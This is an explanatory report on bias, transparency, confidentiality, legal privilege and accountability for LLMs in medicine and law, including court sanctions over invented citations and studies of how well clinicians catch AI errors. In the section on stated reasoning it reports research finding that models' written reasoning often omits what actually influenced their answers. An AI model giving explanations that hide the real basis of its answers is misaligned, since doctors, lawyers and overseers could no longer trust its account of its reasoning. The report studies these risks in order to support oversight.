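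The models that predicted courts' actual sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased, presumably because they had learned the courts' habits along with the law. The average prediction was still wrong by more than five years. Newer models were no less biased than older ones, although most of those tested were small or mid-sized.

Hu and colleagues also use an invented example to show that equal accuracy does not guarantee fairness. If the correct sentence is 150 months and a model gives men 100 months and women 200, its error is 50 months for both groups, but the women serve twice as long as the men.

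In a test of legal advice, *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) described a Czech divorce to four models and asked how the parents should share the children's time. The parents were called either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2, and one of them had a problem such as heavy drinking or hidden debt. When the problem was repeated violence towards the other parent, GPT-5 nano gave the violent parent an average of 2% of the time if it was Adam and 22% if it was Eve. The pattern reversed with neutral labels, where the violent parent got 15% as Parent1, who corresponds to Adam, and 5% as Parent2.

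These averages vary widely and come from at most 20 runs each. The gap is also one of the largest among nine problems, so it may be partly due to chance. Between 9% and 20% of each model's answers were unusable, and Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary.

Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024. A model that predicts court decisions may need to reflect that pattern, but one that advises on what is best for the children should not. A provider should therefore state whether its product predicts or advises before anyone tests it for fairness.

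### Language, dialect and writing style

Equal quality of service matters most for products that the public uses directly. If a legal aid chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 75% in Spanish, it is unfair to Spanish speakers even if it never mentions ethnicity. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) focuses on dialect because everyone writes to a chatbot in some dialect, whether or not they state their identity.

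Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether models respond to demographic cues in users' language. They took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and people whose demographic details were known, and added a question to the end of each, such as whether a symptom needs medical attention. The correct answer did not depend on who was asking. Even so, Llama 3 answered nearly half of the medical questions differently for Black and White users, and overall it was more likely to tell Black users to seek care.

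That share is probably higher than it would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers picked the medical and legal questions each model was most uncertain about. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, so some of the effect may come from what people had been discussing. Still, a test that only swaps labels or names would miss any effect of how patients write.

### Why public tests often don't fit a deployed system

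A system can also cause representational harm, which means portraying a group unfavourably, demeaning it or ignoring it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a clinical model may give two patients the same final answer but add an assumption about one patient's lifestyle or willingness to take medicine. If the discharge assistant describes one patient as "non-compliant" and another as having "missed some doses", the next doctor may treat them differently.

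Researchers have published many tests for representational harms. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate LLM systems, mostly at technology companies. All 12 had rejected public tests that were not specific enough to their system, and five could not use any public test.

Some tests did not measure what they were meant to. One interviewee examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias and found that many examples merely contained gender keywords. Half the interviewees were uneasy about public datasets because a model may have been trained on them. Others could not tell what score should worry them, or had customer data that they could not send to an outside tool. One interviewee needed about 30 cases that must never fail after an update, but most public tests are much larger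 and don't indicate which cases matter most.

Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 people they did not know, and only one agreed to an interview. People who had struggled with public tests may have been more willing to talk, so the study shows what goes wrong but not how often. Public tests are likely to fit a hospital's needs at least as poorly, since a test about stereotypes in chat reveals little about discharge letters. A hospital would do better to write test pairs from its own records and have clinicians read both letters.

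### Does mitigation remove bias or hide it?

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore demographics. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes prompt changes as promising. In the triage audit, however, the results depended on the model. With such an instruction, Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 without loss of accuracy, but the share of pairs that differed rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano.

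Fairness scores can also improve because a model has become useless. When Young and Matthews asked Gemini to reason step by step, it assigned 93% of patients to the most urgent level. Women and men then fared almost equally, with a ratio of 1.00, but the model was no longer doing triage. A fairness criterion therefore needs an accuracy criterion alongside it. In the sentencing test, adding randomness reduced the number of significant biases, probably by hiding them in noise, which does not help the defendants.

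Reasoning does not reliably reduce bias in law either. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026), which includes tests on pairs of defendant profiles that differ only in race, reports that reasoning resolved some biases but created more.

Removing names and group labels works better when nothing else reveals the group. *COFT* (2026) proposes a masking method and reports that it works best on explicit words and does not detect every indirect cue. For example, a prescription for contraceptive pills reveals a patient's sex. Masking can also remove facts that the model needs. Young and Matthews removed age, which matters in triage, along with name and sex, and all five models then agreed less with the human triage decisions.

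Developers can instead change the training, for example by adding swapped versions of cases to the data or rewarding consistent answers. Adding more real records could make bias worse if they record unequal treatment, as the sentencing results suggest. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) describes a model that scores each step of another model's reasoning about defendants. In one case, two chains of reasoning both reached "high risk", and the one that relied on race got the lower score. But the scoring model sometimes gave a higher score to reasoning that led to a biased decision than to reasoning that led to an unbiased one.

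A common criticism is that training only teaches a model to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and leaves the bias in place for subtler cues. The pain study tested this by using only a name to suggest some patients' race. It found no hidden disparity, which counts against the criticism for that task. Kearney and colleagues' results suggest that the criticism may still hold when the cue is writing style.

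For monitoring, Young and Matthews recommend repeating paired tests during use, tracking the results by subgroup, and linking each of the model's recommendations to the final human decision. Paired tests compare two versions of the same case, but real patients' records support only group comparisons, and a small group may take years to produce enough cases. The human decisions can also be biased. If nurses underrate chest pain in women, a model that copies their judgments will agree with the nurses equally well for both sexes, so the hospital's dashboard won't show the bias.

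## What must people be told, and what must stay confidential?

A patient who suspects an LLM has treated her unfairly can't do much about it unless she knows one was involved. Telling her is one kind of transparency, and people use the word for at least three others. The examples in the table are invented.

| What people learn | Example | Who needs it most | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|---|
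| That an LLM is in use | A line in the discharge letter tells the patient that software drafted it | Patients and clients | Read more carefully, object or complain |
| What the system is and where it fails | A document lists the model version, test results and known weak spots | Hospitals, law firms and regulators | Choose, test and restrict a product |
| Where a particular statement comes from | Each dose in the draft links to a line in the medication chart | The doctor or lawyer who signs | Check the statement |
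| How the system reached its answer | An account of why a patient got a low urgency rating | Investigators, and people who contest a decision | Find the cause of an error |

A provider can supply one of these without the others. For example, a chatbot may disclose that it is a machine, as the EU's AI Act generally requires, but give no sources for its output. The item in the last row is the hardest to supply. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) points out that researchers still have only a limited ability to inspect what happens inside an LLM, and that an explanation written afterwards can be plausible but inaccurate.

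### Why a model's stated reasoning can mislead

An LLM writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by choosing likely next tokens. Nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches the calculation behind the answer. If a nurse asks a triage model why it rated a woman's chest pain as less urgent, the model will probably give a reason a nurse would give, such as a normal pulse, even if the real influence was the patient's first name.

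Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps explain the answer, because the model computes it partly from those written steps. But the model also draws on the whole prompt, and it can use a detail there without mentioning it. Liu and Liu give the example of a user who enters her blood test results and asks for advice on diet and exercise. A chatbot may decline to interpret the results, but they can still affect its advice.

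*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, so someone relying on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence. Both models are old now, so the percentages may not apply to their successors.

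Reading explanations one at a time is therefore a poor way to look for bias. Researchers found DeepSeek's bias against women with chest pain by comparing two versions of the same case.

An explanation is still worth reading because it can expose a mistake and give the reader good reason to reject the answer. In the asthma case described earlier, a doctor reading ChatGPT Health's explanation would probably have seen that it contradicted the advice to wait. However, a good explanation is only a weak reason to accept an answer.

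### Why a checkable source is often more useful

A lawyer with the court's judgment in front of her can read the passage and decide whether it supports the point, without needing to know how the assistant found it.

In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration adviser had cited a Court of Appeal case called *Horleston*, which does not exist. The citation he gave belonged to an equal pay dispute. His best guess was that he had accidentally picked up the case from Google's AI search. The judges then asked Google's AI about *Horleston*, wording the question slightly differently each time, and it named several different panels of judges as having decided the case. Every name was plausible for the period. Asking the AI for more detail made the invented case look more real, whereas looking up the citation exposed it at once.

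The tribunal has since changed its claim form for judicial review to require a lawyer to confirm that each cited authority exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the proposition. A law firm could test a research assistant on the same three points and score them separately, because software can check the first two but the third usually takes a lawyer. The equivalent for the discharge assistant is a link from each medicine to its chart entry.

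Cited sources don't show what an answer leaves out, and some outputs have no source to cite. An urgency rating, for example, is a judgement about the whole case, so a link to the patient's pulse doesn't justify it. For ratings like that, the hospital has to rely mostly on tests of the system's past performance.

### Disclosure, trust and the right to refuse

People tend to trust someone less after learning that they used AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found this in 13 experiments on various kinds of work, and trust fell further when someone else exposed the use. The effect can be small in medicine. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), researchers at Duke University showed patient advisers replies to medical messages. The advisers slightly preferred the AI-drafted replies, but were slightly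 less satisfied when told that AI was the author.

Lower trust isn't necessarily bad. A patient who trusts her letter a little less may compare the list of medicines with the boxes in her cupboard, which a careful hospital would want. But the loss of trust gives each doctor or lawyer a reason not to disclose, so the hospital or firm should make disclosure a standing rule instead of leaving it to individuals.

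Telling someone that an LLM will be used is different from asking her permission. A right to refuse matters most when the LLM sends her information to someone new or influences a decision about her. A therapist who wants software to record and summarise a session should ask first. A lawyer should give a client the chance to refuse before putting her file into a tool that learns from it, as the American Bar Association committee also says. A doctor who uses an LLM to find last month's blood test in the hospital's own system probably doesn't need to ask, provided the record stays there.

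The discharge assistant falls in between. A doctor checks and signs the letter, but an outside company may process the record. It would be reasonable to tell every patient and let them opt out. The extra work is manageable. If a hospital discharges 200 patients a week, 5% opt out, and each of their letters takes a doctor 15 minutes longer, the hospital needs another two and a half hours of doctors' time a week. It has to provide that time, because patients don't have much of a choice if opting out means waiting three weeks for a letter.

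Some patients, such as those who are unconscious, can't consent to automated triage, and an emergency department queue is a bad place to explain it. The hospital should have good evidence that the tool is safe before using it on anyone, and should offer a nurse's assessment to patients who object.

### Where a confidential record goes

Copies of a discharge summary or a legal question can remain in several places. The table shows where a patient's record or a client's file goes in a typical system that runs on a provider's servers.

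| Step | What happens | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Software copies in the notes, or a lawyer pastes in a document | More information leaves than the task needs | Send only the necessary parts, and mask names where the answer doesn't depend on them |
| Provider's storage | The provider keeps the prompt and the answer for a time | Staff, hackers or a court order can reach them | A contract that forbids storage or limits it to a short period |
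| Logs | The hospital or provider records activity to find faults and investigate errors | An extra copy with weaker protection | Restricted access and a fixed date for deletion |
| Retrieval | Software searches stored documents and adds the best matches to the prompt | One client's document appears in another client's answer | Check the user's permissions before the search |
| Training | The provider uses conversations to improve a later model | The model repeats private text, and nobody can reliably remove it | Exclude the data by contract and by default |

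Masking at the first step, like professionals' own changes to their prompts, may produce an answer that fits a slightly different case from the real one.

Giving an AI agent access to confidential files can count as submitting them to it, even if the user keeps them on their own computer. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes a trademark dispute in which Airbnb had given confidential documents to Alan Tillman, who was defending himself without a lawyer. Tillman let Codex, an OpenAI agent, work in the folder that held them, and argued that he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December 2026 the judge ruled that this access counted as submission and barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material.

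The court's order had required Tillman to certify in advance that he could delete everything from the AI tool. He admitted that he couldn't vouch for the provider's storage and backups, even though he was paying for a business account. Probably few users could. A user's promise to delete data is reliable only if the provider makes the same promise, so a hospital or law firm needs that promise in its contract with the provider.

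A provider's employees and contractors may also read what it stores. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action alleging that staff at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven, but a deployer should ask any provider who can open a conversation and for what purpose.

Under an arrangement called zero data retention, a provider does not keep prompts and answers, with some exceptions. This protects confidentiality but can make an error harder to investigate. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed an AI system to do and what it did, according to Robinson's *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026). The memo creates no new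 duty to keep records. A hospital can protect confidentiality and still investigate errors by using zero data retention and keeping its own restricted log of the kind described earlier.

Retrieval needs particular care in a law firm because two clients may have opposing interests. The software typically converts each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looks for the documents closest to the question. A search across the whole firm could therefore return a relevant memo from the wrong client's file. Telling the LLM to keep the memo secret is a weak safeguard, since a user may find a way around the instruction and the memo can influence the answer anyway. The software has to exclude the memo before passing any documents to the LLM.

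Training is the hardest step to undo. A model can memorize a passage word for word if it appears often enough in the training text, and the right prompt may make the model repeat it. Liu and Liu explain that an operator can delete stored conversations, user profiles, search indexes and summaries, but cannot promise to remove what a model has already learned. They want providers to exclude sensitive conversations from training unless the user explicitly agrees. A provider that offers a "delete my data" button should explain this limit on deletion beside it.

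### Health chatbots outside the clinic

Consumer health chatbots raise the same problems, but no hospital negotiates the contract. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, and newer products can connect to medical records and wearable devices. Users may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, partly because it responds warmly, and may assume that a doctor's duty of confidentiality applies.

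Liu and Liu explain that in the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, generally covers only organizations such as hospitals and insurers, and the companies that work for them. The same sentence about depression can be protected in a clinic's messaging system but fall outside HIPAA in an app. The app's owner may then be able to use it for advertising or profiling. Removing the user's name gives limited protection, because a year of sleep and heart-rate data combined with the dates of a few appointments may identify her.

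Liu and Liu propose that consent should depend on what the user reveals:

| What the user enters | Consent | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| General health questions | Ordinary terms of service | Limited period, which the user can adjust |
| Mental health disclosures outside a crisis | A separate, brief request | Not routinely saved if the user declines, and the chat continues |
| Signs of a crisis | No request before help is offered | Only as long as safety review or the law requires |
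| A long-term personal history | Explicit permission, renewed from time to time | Deleted automatically unless the user renews |

The third row is the most clearly right, because someone who has just written that she wants to die should see a crisis line rather than a form. The second row is also sensible, because it makes privacy the default. Liu and Liu want providers to test whether users understand the request and to count how many give up, not just how many click "agree".

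Software has to process a message before it can determine which row applies. "I've stopped taking my tablets" could be a general question, a sign of depression or the start of an emergency. Liu and Liu accept that some initial processing must happen under the general terms, and limit it to classification without routine storage. They also recognise that the design suits a dedicated health app better than a general chatbot. A general chatbot would have to scan every conversation for health content, which would itself create a privacy problem.

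Teenagers are another hard case because requiring a parent's permission protects their data but may stop a 14-year-old from asking for help with a problem at home. Liu and Liu want crisis help to be available without waiting for that permission. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested parts of their framework in practice, so it is more a good list of design questions than a proven solution.

### Does legal privilege cover conversations with a chatbot?

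Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential conversations with her lawyer from the other side and the court. In the United States, a related rule protects "work product", which is material someone prepares for a lawsuit. In February 2026, American judges began ruling on how both apply to chatbots, and they don't agree.

The strictest ruling is Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*. Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors, had lawyers but used Claude to work out his defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. Judge Rakoff gave three reasons why the documents were not privileged. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose data to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner's lawyers had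 not told him to use Claude, so the question was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, which tells users that it can't give any. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work-product rule did not protect them either, because on Rakoff's reading it covers lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had no part in the documents.

Other judges have been more protective, mostly towards people without lawyers. The table is based on the opinion itself, a tracker from the law firm Crowell (2026), and Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*

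| Ruling | Who used the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, New York | A defendant who had lawyers but acted alone | No protection |
| *Warner*, Michigan | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *Morgan*, Colorado | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product can be protected, but he must name the tool |
| *Tate Group*, under Texas's rule | A company's representative | Most chats protected, after the judge read them |
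| *Fontainebleau*, Florida | A defendant in a defamation suit | No blanket protection, but he may claim it for particular documents |

The main disagreement is over whether typing something into a chatbot counts as disclosing it to a third party. Rakoff treated Anthropic as a third party like any other. The judge in *Warner* held that programs such as ChatGPT are "tools, not persons", and that work product loses its protection only when it goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. Both positions are defensible, partly because privilege depends on confidentiality, while the work-product rule mainly stops one side from benefiting from the other's preparation.

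*Fontainebleau*, decided in October 2026, is probably the most useful guide because the judge considered why someone created a document rather than which software they used. Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the hotel will get some of the defendant's chats because they may show whether he meant to harm it. By mid-2026, Baker Donelson had counted at least eight American rulings, but no appeals court had reviewed any of them, so a client can't safely rely on them elsewhere.

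A confidential business account may not solve the problem. Rakoff's first reason applies no matter how well the provider protects the data. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning also applies to some business services. Rakoff left open whether a chatbot might count as the lawyer's agent if the lawyer told the client to use it. Law firms should therefore warn clients at the first meeting not to discuss the case with a chatbot on their own.

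In Britain, the Upper Tribunal took an even stricter view of public chatbots, observing that uploading confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. The adviser in the *Horleston* case had uploaded clients' decision letters to get summaries. The law firm Spencer West notes in *Pasting away privilege* (2026) that the tribunal called these tools "open-source" when they are private, company-hosted services. Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that lawyers should consider what technically happens to an uploaded document when they interpret the ruling.

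The critics are right that a letter sent to one company's servers is not publicly available online. But the practical advice stays much the same, because a lawyer can breach confidentiality by sending a client's letter to even one outsider without permission.

### Does disclosure shift the burden to the patient?

Critics of disclosure argue that it protects the company more than the user. Few people read a privacy policy, and fewer could judge the system it describes, yet the policy can later be used against them. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had agreed to terms that mention sharing data with third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). In Heppner's case, Rakoff likewise relied on a policy that Heppner may never have opened.

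Stricter rules can also burden people without lawyers the most. The judge in *Morgan* allowed AI use on confidential documents only if the provider's contract forbids training on them and permits deletion. She acknowledged that this excludes most free and cheap tools, which are the ones people representing themselves are likely to have.

Nobody can challenge or audit a system without information about it, even if most people never use that information. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling that the prompts an expert witness's team used to choose her documents are part of the basis for her opinion. The other side can now ask whether those prompts filtered out inconvenient evidence. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts, which shows why a duty to keep records has to come before a duty to disclose them.

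This reply is convincing when the disclosure's readers have the skill and motive to examine it, as an opposing lawyer, a regulator or a hospital's safety team would. It is much less convincing for someone using a health app alone. That person needs to know that they are talking to a machine, who can see what they type and where to find human help. The app should be safe even for users who ignore this information. Detailed documentation should go to people who can test it, and a provider shouldn't be able to substitute a patient's click on "agree" for those reviewers' approval.

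## Who answers for an error, and does human review prevent it?

Accountability gives patients and regulators a way to act once they know what went wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues base their definition of accountability on the scholar Mark Bovens's account of a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. For example, the actor may be a hospital and the forum may be a court or regulator.

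A hospital that publishes how often its discharge assistant omits allergies is transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody can question or penalise it. Liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, is different from both. An insurer can settle a patient's claim without anyone finding out why her discharge letter was wrong, so the same fault may harm the next patient.

### What researchers know about accountability

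Chaturvedi and colleagues selected 122 studies from January 2022 to March 2026 out of 4,512 records. They sorted the ways of making LLM applications accountable into four families. The examples below are invented, and the last column draws on weaknesses the team describes.

| Family | Example for the discharge assistant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Software blocks a draft that breaks a rule | A false statement that breaks no rule gets through |
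| Human oversight | A doctor checks and signs each letter | An overloaded doctor signs without checking |
| Organisational governance | A committee reviews incidents | The committee meets but never changes anything |
| Documentation and traceability | A log shows which model wrote the draft | The log shows what happened, not whether it was correct |

They also found four gaps. Studies often call for a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information, or with what authority to overrule the system. Researchers have no shared measures of accountability, so they measure hallucination and bias but not whether oversight or redress works. Technical and governance researchers rarely connect their work. Few studies test whether reviewers stop harmful outputs.

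The last gap also limits what the review can recommend. Chaturvedi and colleagues rated only 28 of the 122 studies as high quality, and 23 were purely conceptual. They propose a framework, LAAF, that combines measures from all four families, but they have not validated it. LAAF also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, but an agent that can place orders may place one before the review starts.

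### Tracing two errors

Suppose a patient's penicillin allergy appears only in a scanned letter. The AI assistant drafting her discharge summary can't read scans, so the draft states that she has no known allergies. A hospital doctor signs the summary. Her family doctor then prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and she has a severe reaction.

The hospital doctor answers for her signature, but other people's decisions affect how much of the blame is hers. If the provider warned in its instructions that the assistant does not process scans, the hospital should have arranged for someone to read them. If the provider knew this but left it out, the provider has more to answer for. The hospital also has something to answer for if it gave the doctor 30 letters to sign in the last half hour of her shift. The company that trained the LLM probably has the least to answer for, because its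 model never received the scan.

In the legal example, an AI research assistant generates a nonexistent precedent and a lawyer cites it in a brief. The product's provider could have checked automatically that the precedent existed, and the law firm could have trained its staff better. A court will mostly ask whether the lawyer checked the precedent before filing, since that was her duty, but a firm that wants to prevent a repeat has to investigate the earlier steps too.

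The table adapts the list of actors and records in the LAAF review to these two errors.

| Who answers | For what | Records for the missing allergy | Records for the invented precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM provider | The model and its known limits | Model version, test results, update notices | The same |
| Product provider | What enters the prompt, and automatic checks | The list of documents retrieved and the original draft | The search results and any citation checks |
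| Deployer | Choice of product, rules and staffing | Acceptance test, named owner, number of letters per doctor | Policy on AI use, training records |
| Professional | Checking and signing | Edits to the draft, time of signature | The judgments she opened, the brief as filed |

These records are useful only if investigators can link them to the same letter or brief. Without both the original draft and the signed letter, nobody can tell whether the assistant left out the allergy or the doctor deleted it. The hospital also needs to secure access to the provider's records before anything goes wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that accountability most often breaks down between the deployer and the LLM provider, because a hospital has no authority over that company. The hospital can only rely on its contract, choose another model, or hope that a regulator steps in.

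### Invented citations in court

Courts already hold lawyers accountable for LLM errors. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court filings, mostly fake citations. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026).

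Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These 582 decisions make up about two fifths of the American total. Most of the rest probably involve people who represented themselves.

More lawyers use LLMs, and judges and opponents now know to look for fake citations, so the figures don't show that lawyers are becoming more careless. Charlotin also explains that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all AI use in court. It can't include a false citation that nobody noticed, and a few entries involve AI use that someone alleged but no court confirmed.

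Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a Cleveland lawyer, suing the city for a client, filed a brief in 2025 that cited four nonexistent cases. The city's lawyers noticed about two weeks later. When the court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. At a hearing, she offered three other cases and did not admit to using AI until the judge asked. The judge fined her $7,500.

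On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely. The suspension also covers neglect of other clients and false statements to courts, so it is not the usual penalty for four invented citations. She might well have faced a lighter one if she had admitted the mistake at once.

Other penalties vary widely:

- A Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.
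- A New York judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
- An Alabama case led to an order for more than $55,000 in opposing counsel's fees. The court also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

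None of this money goes to the lawyer's own client. The Ohio client avoided being held in contempt, but the New York client presumably lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct.

Courts are also trying to prevent errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider having software do part of this work. Software can easily detect a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but the Ohio lawyer also misrepresented seven real cases, and errors of that kind are much harder to detect automatically.

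### Who compensates the injured person?

A patient or client who wants compensation usually has to negotiate a settlement or sue. In a malpractice claim, the claimant must show that the professional fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. The patient with the penicillin allergy could argue that a competent doctor would have compared the letter with the whole record. The doctor might reply that her colleagues all rely on the assistant's allergy list, but a common practice can still be careless. As tools improve, patients could also sue doctors who ignored a tool's correct warning.

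A sanction can be much smaller than compensation. Two former clients of the Ohio lawyer won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, over 80 times her fine for the fake citations. That judgment concerned a dispute with a roofing company and was unrelated to AI.

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. Many legal systems don't require proof that the maker was careless, which helps a patient who can't see how the software was built. She still has to show that the product was defective and caused her injury. The EU's revised product liability directive of 2024 expressly counts software as a product.

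A provider will probably argue that its instructions told the doctor to check every draft. This is a reasonable defence if doctors can realistically catch the errors. It's much weaker if the provider's own tests show that they usually miss them, because the provider then knew that its main safeguard didn't work.

A regulator can also partly settle who answers for an error before one occurs. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, Utah lets companies test AI under agreements that temporarily relax some rules and can include restitution to users and civil fines.

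### How well do people catch errors?

Almost every proposal for medicine and law relies on a professional to check the output. The benefit depends on the share of errors the professional catches. For example, if a hospital used a model to produce 10,000 documents and 2% contained an error, reviewers would have 200 errors to catch. Reviewers who caught 70% would miss 60, while reviewers who caught 40% would miss 120, putting twice as many patients at risk from the same model.

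Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors respond to advice that cites sources. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer and citations from CORA, an LLM-based assistant. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

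The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The citations made CORA more persuasive whether or not it was right:

| Situation | Doctor thought a citation supported CORA | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
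| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row is worrying, although it covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have come from harder questions. Still, these doctors had looked at the sources and been asked to judge them. Links to sources help a reviewer only if the linked passages support the claims, and a provider should test whether they do before relying on the reviewer to notice when they don't.

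The doctors also failed to adopt CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where it was right and they were wrong. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that CORA alone was right on about 87% of the questions that three doctors rated, slightly more often than the doctors who used it. This comparison is approximate because the sets of questions differ a little, but it shows that human review can remove correct statements as well as errors.

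Training doesn't solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Patel, in a healthcare newsletter, reports that the first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 14 points lower. The second group's share of correct top diagnoses was 18.3 points lower.

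About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the errors lowered the scores of those who did by around 20 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it measures the harm from bad advice compared with good advice, not the overall effect of having the tool. Real models also make fewer serious errors than the researchers inserted.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A hospital can reduce the extra work. If accepting a draft takes one click and correcting it takes six, doctors have an incentive to accept it.

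*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence on the other side. It reports a trial in real clinics, where some doctors received an LLM's assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of doctors who had received no assessment. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong one. The notes were so similar that the assessments may not have influenced the doctors much.

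The court decisions prove that some invented cases get past lawyers' review. They can't show what share lawyers catch, because a lawyer who deletes a fake citation before filing leaves no public record of it.

### What makes oversight real

Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, in which someone formally signs off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. Substantive review requires a reviewer with time, competence, evidence, and the authority to overrule the system.

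The time needed for review is the easiest part to calculate. If a careful check takes four minutes, 10,000 documents need about 667 hours. A hospital that schedules half of that is making its doctors skim, perhaps without realizing it. The Delaware lawyer who received the brief at the last minute also had little chance to find the errors, but his signature made him answerable for them.

A competent reviewer must know enough to disagree with the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. Hospitals often leave discharge letters to junior doctors, who may be the people most likely to miss a mistake.

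A reviewer needs evidence that lets her reach her own conclusion. To check an allergy list, for example, she needs the patient's record open beside the draft. An explanation written by the model is a poor substitute. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

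A reviewer also needs to be able to reject a draft without suffering for it. A doctor who is allowed to rewrite a letter but must stay late to do it will rewrite fewer letters. Managers who rank doctors by letters signed per hour discourage rewriting further.

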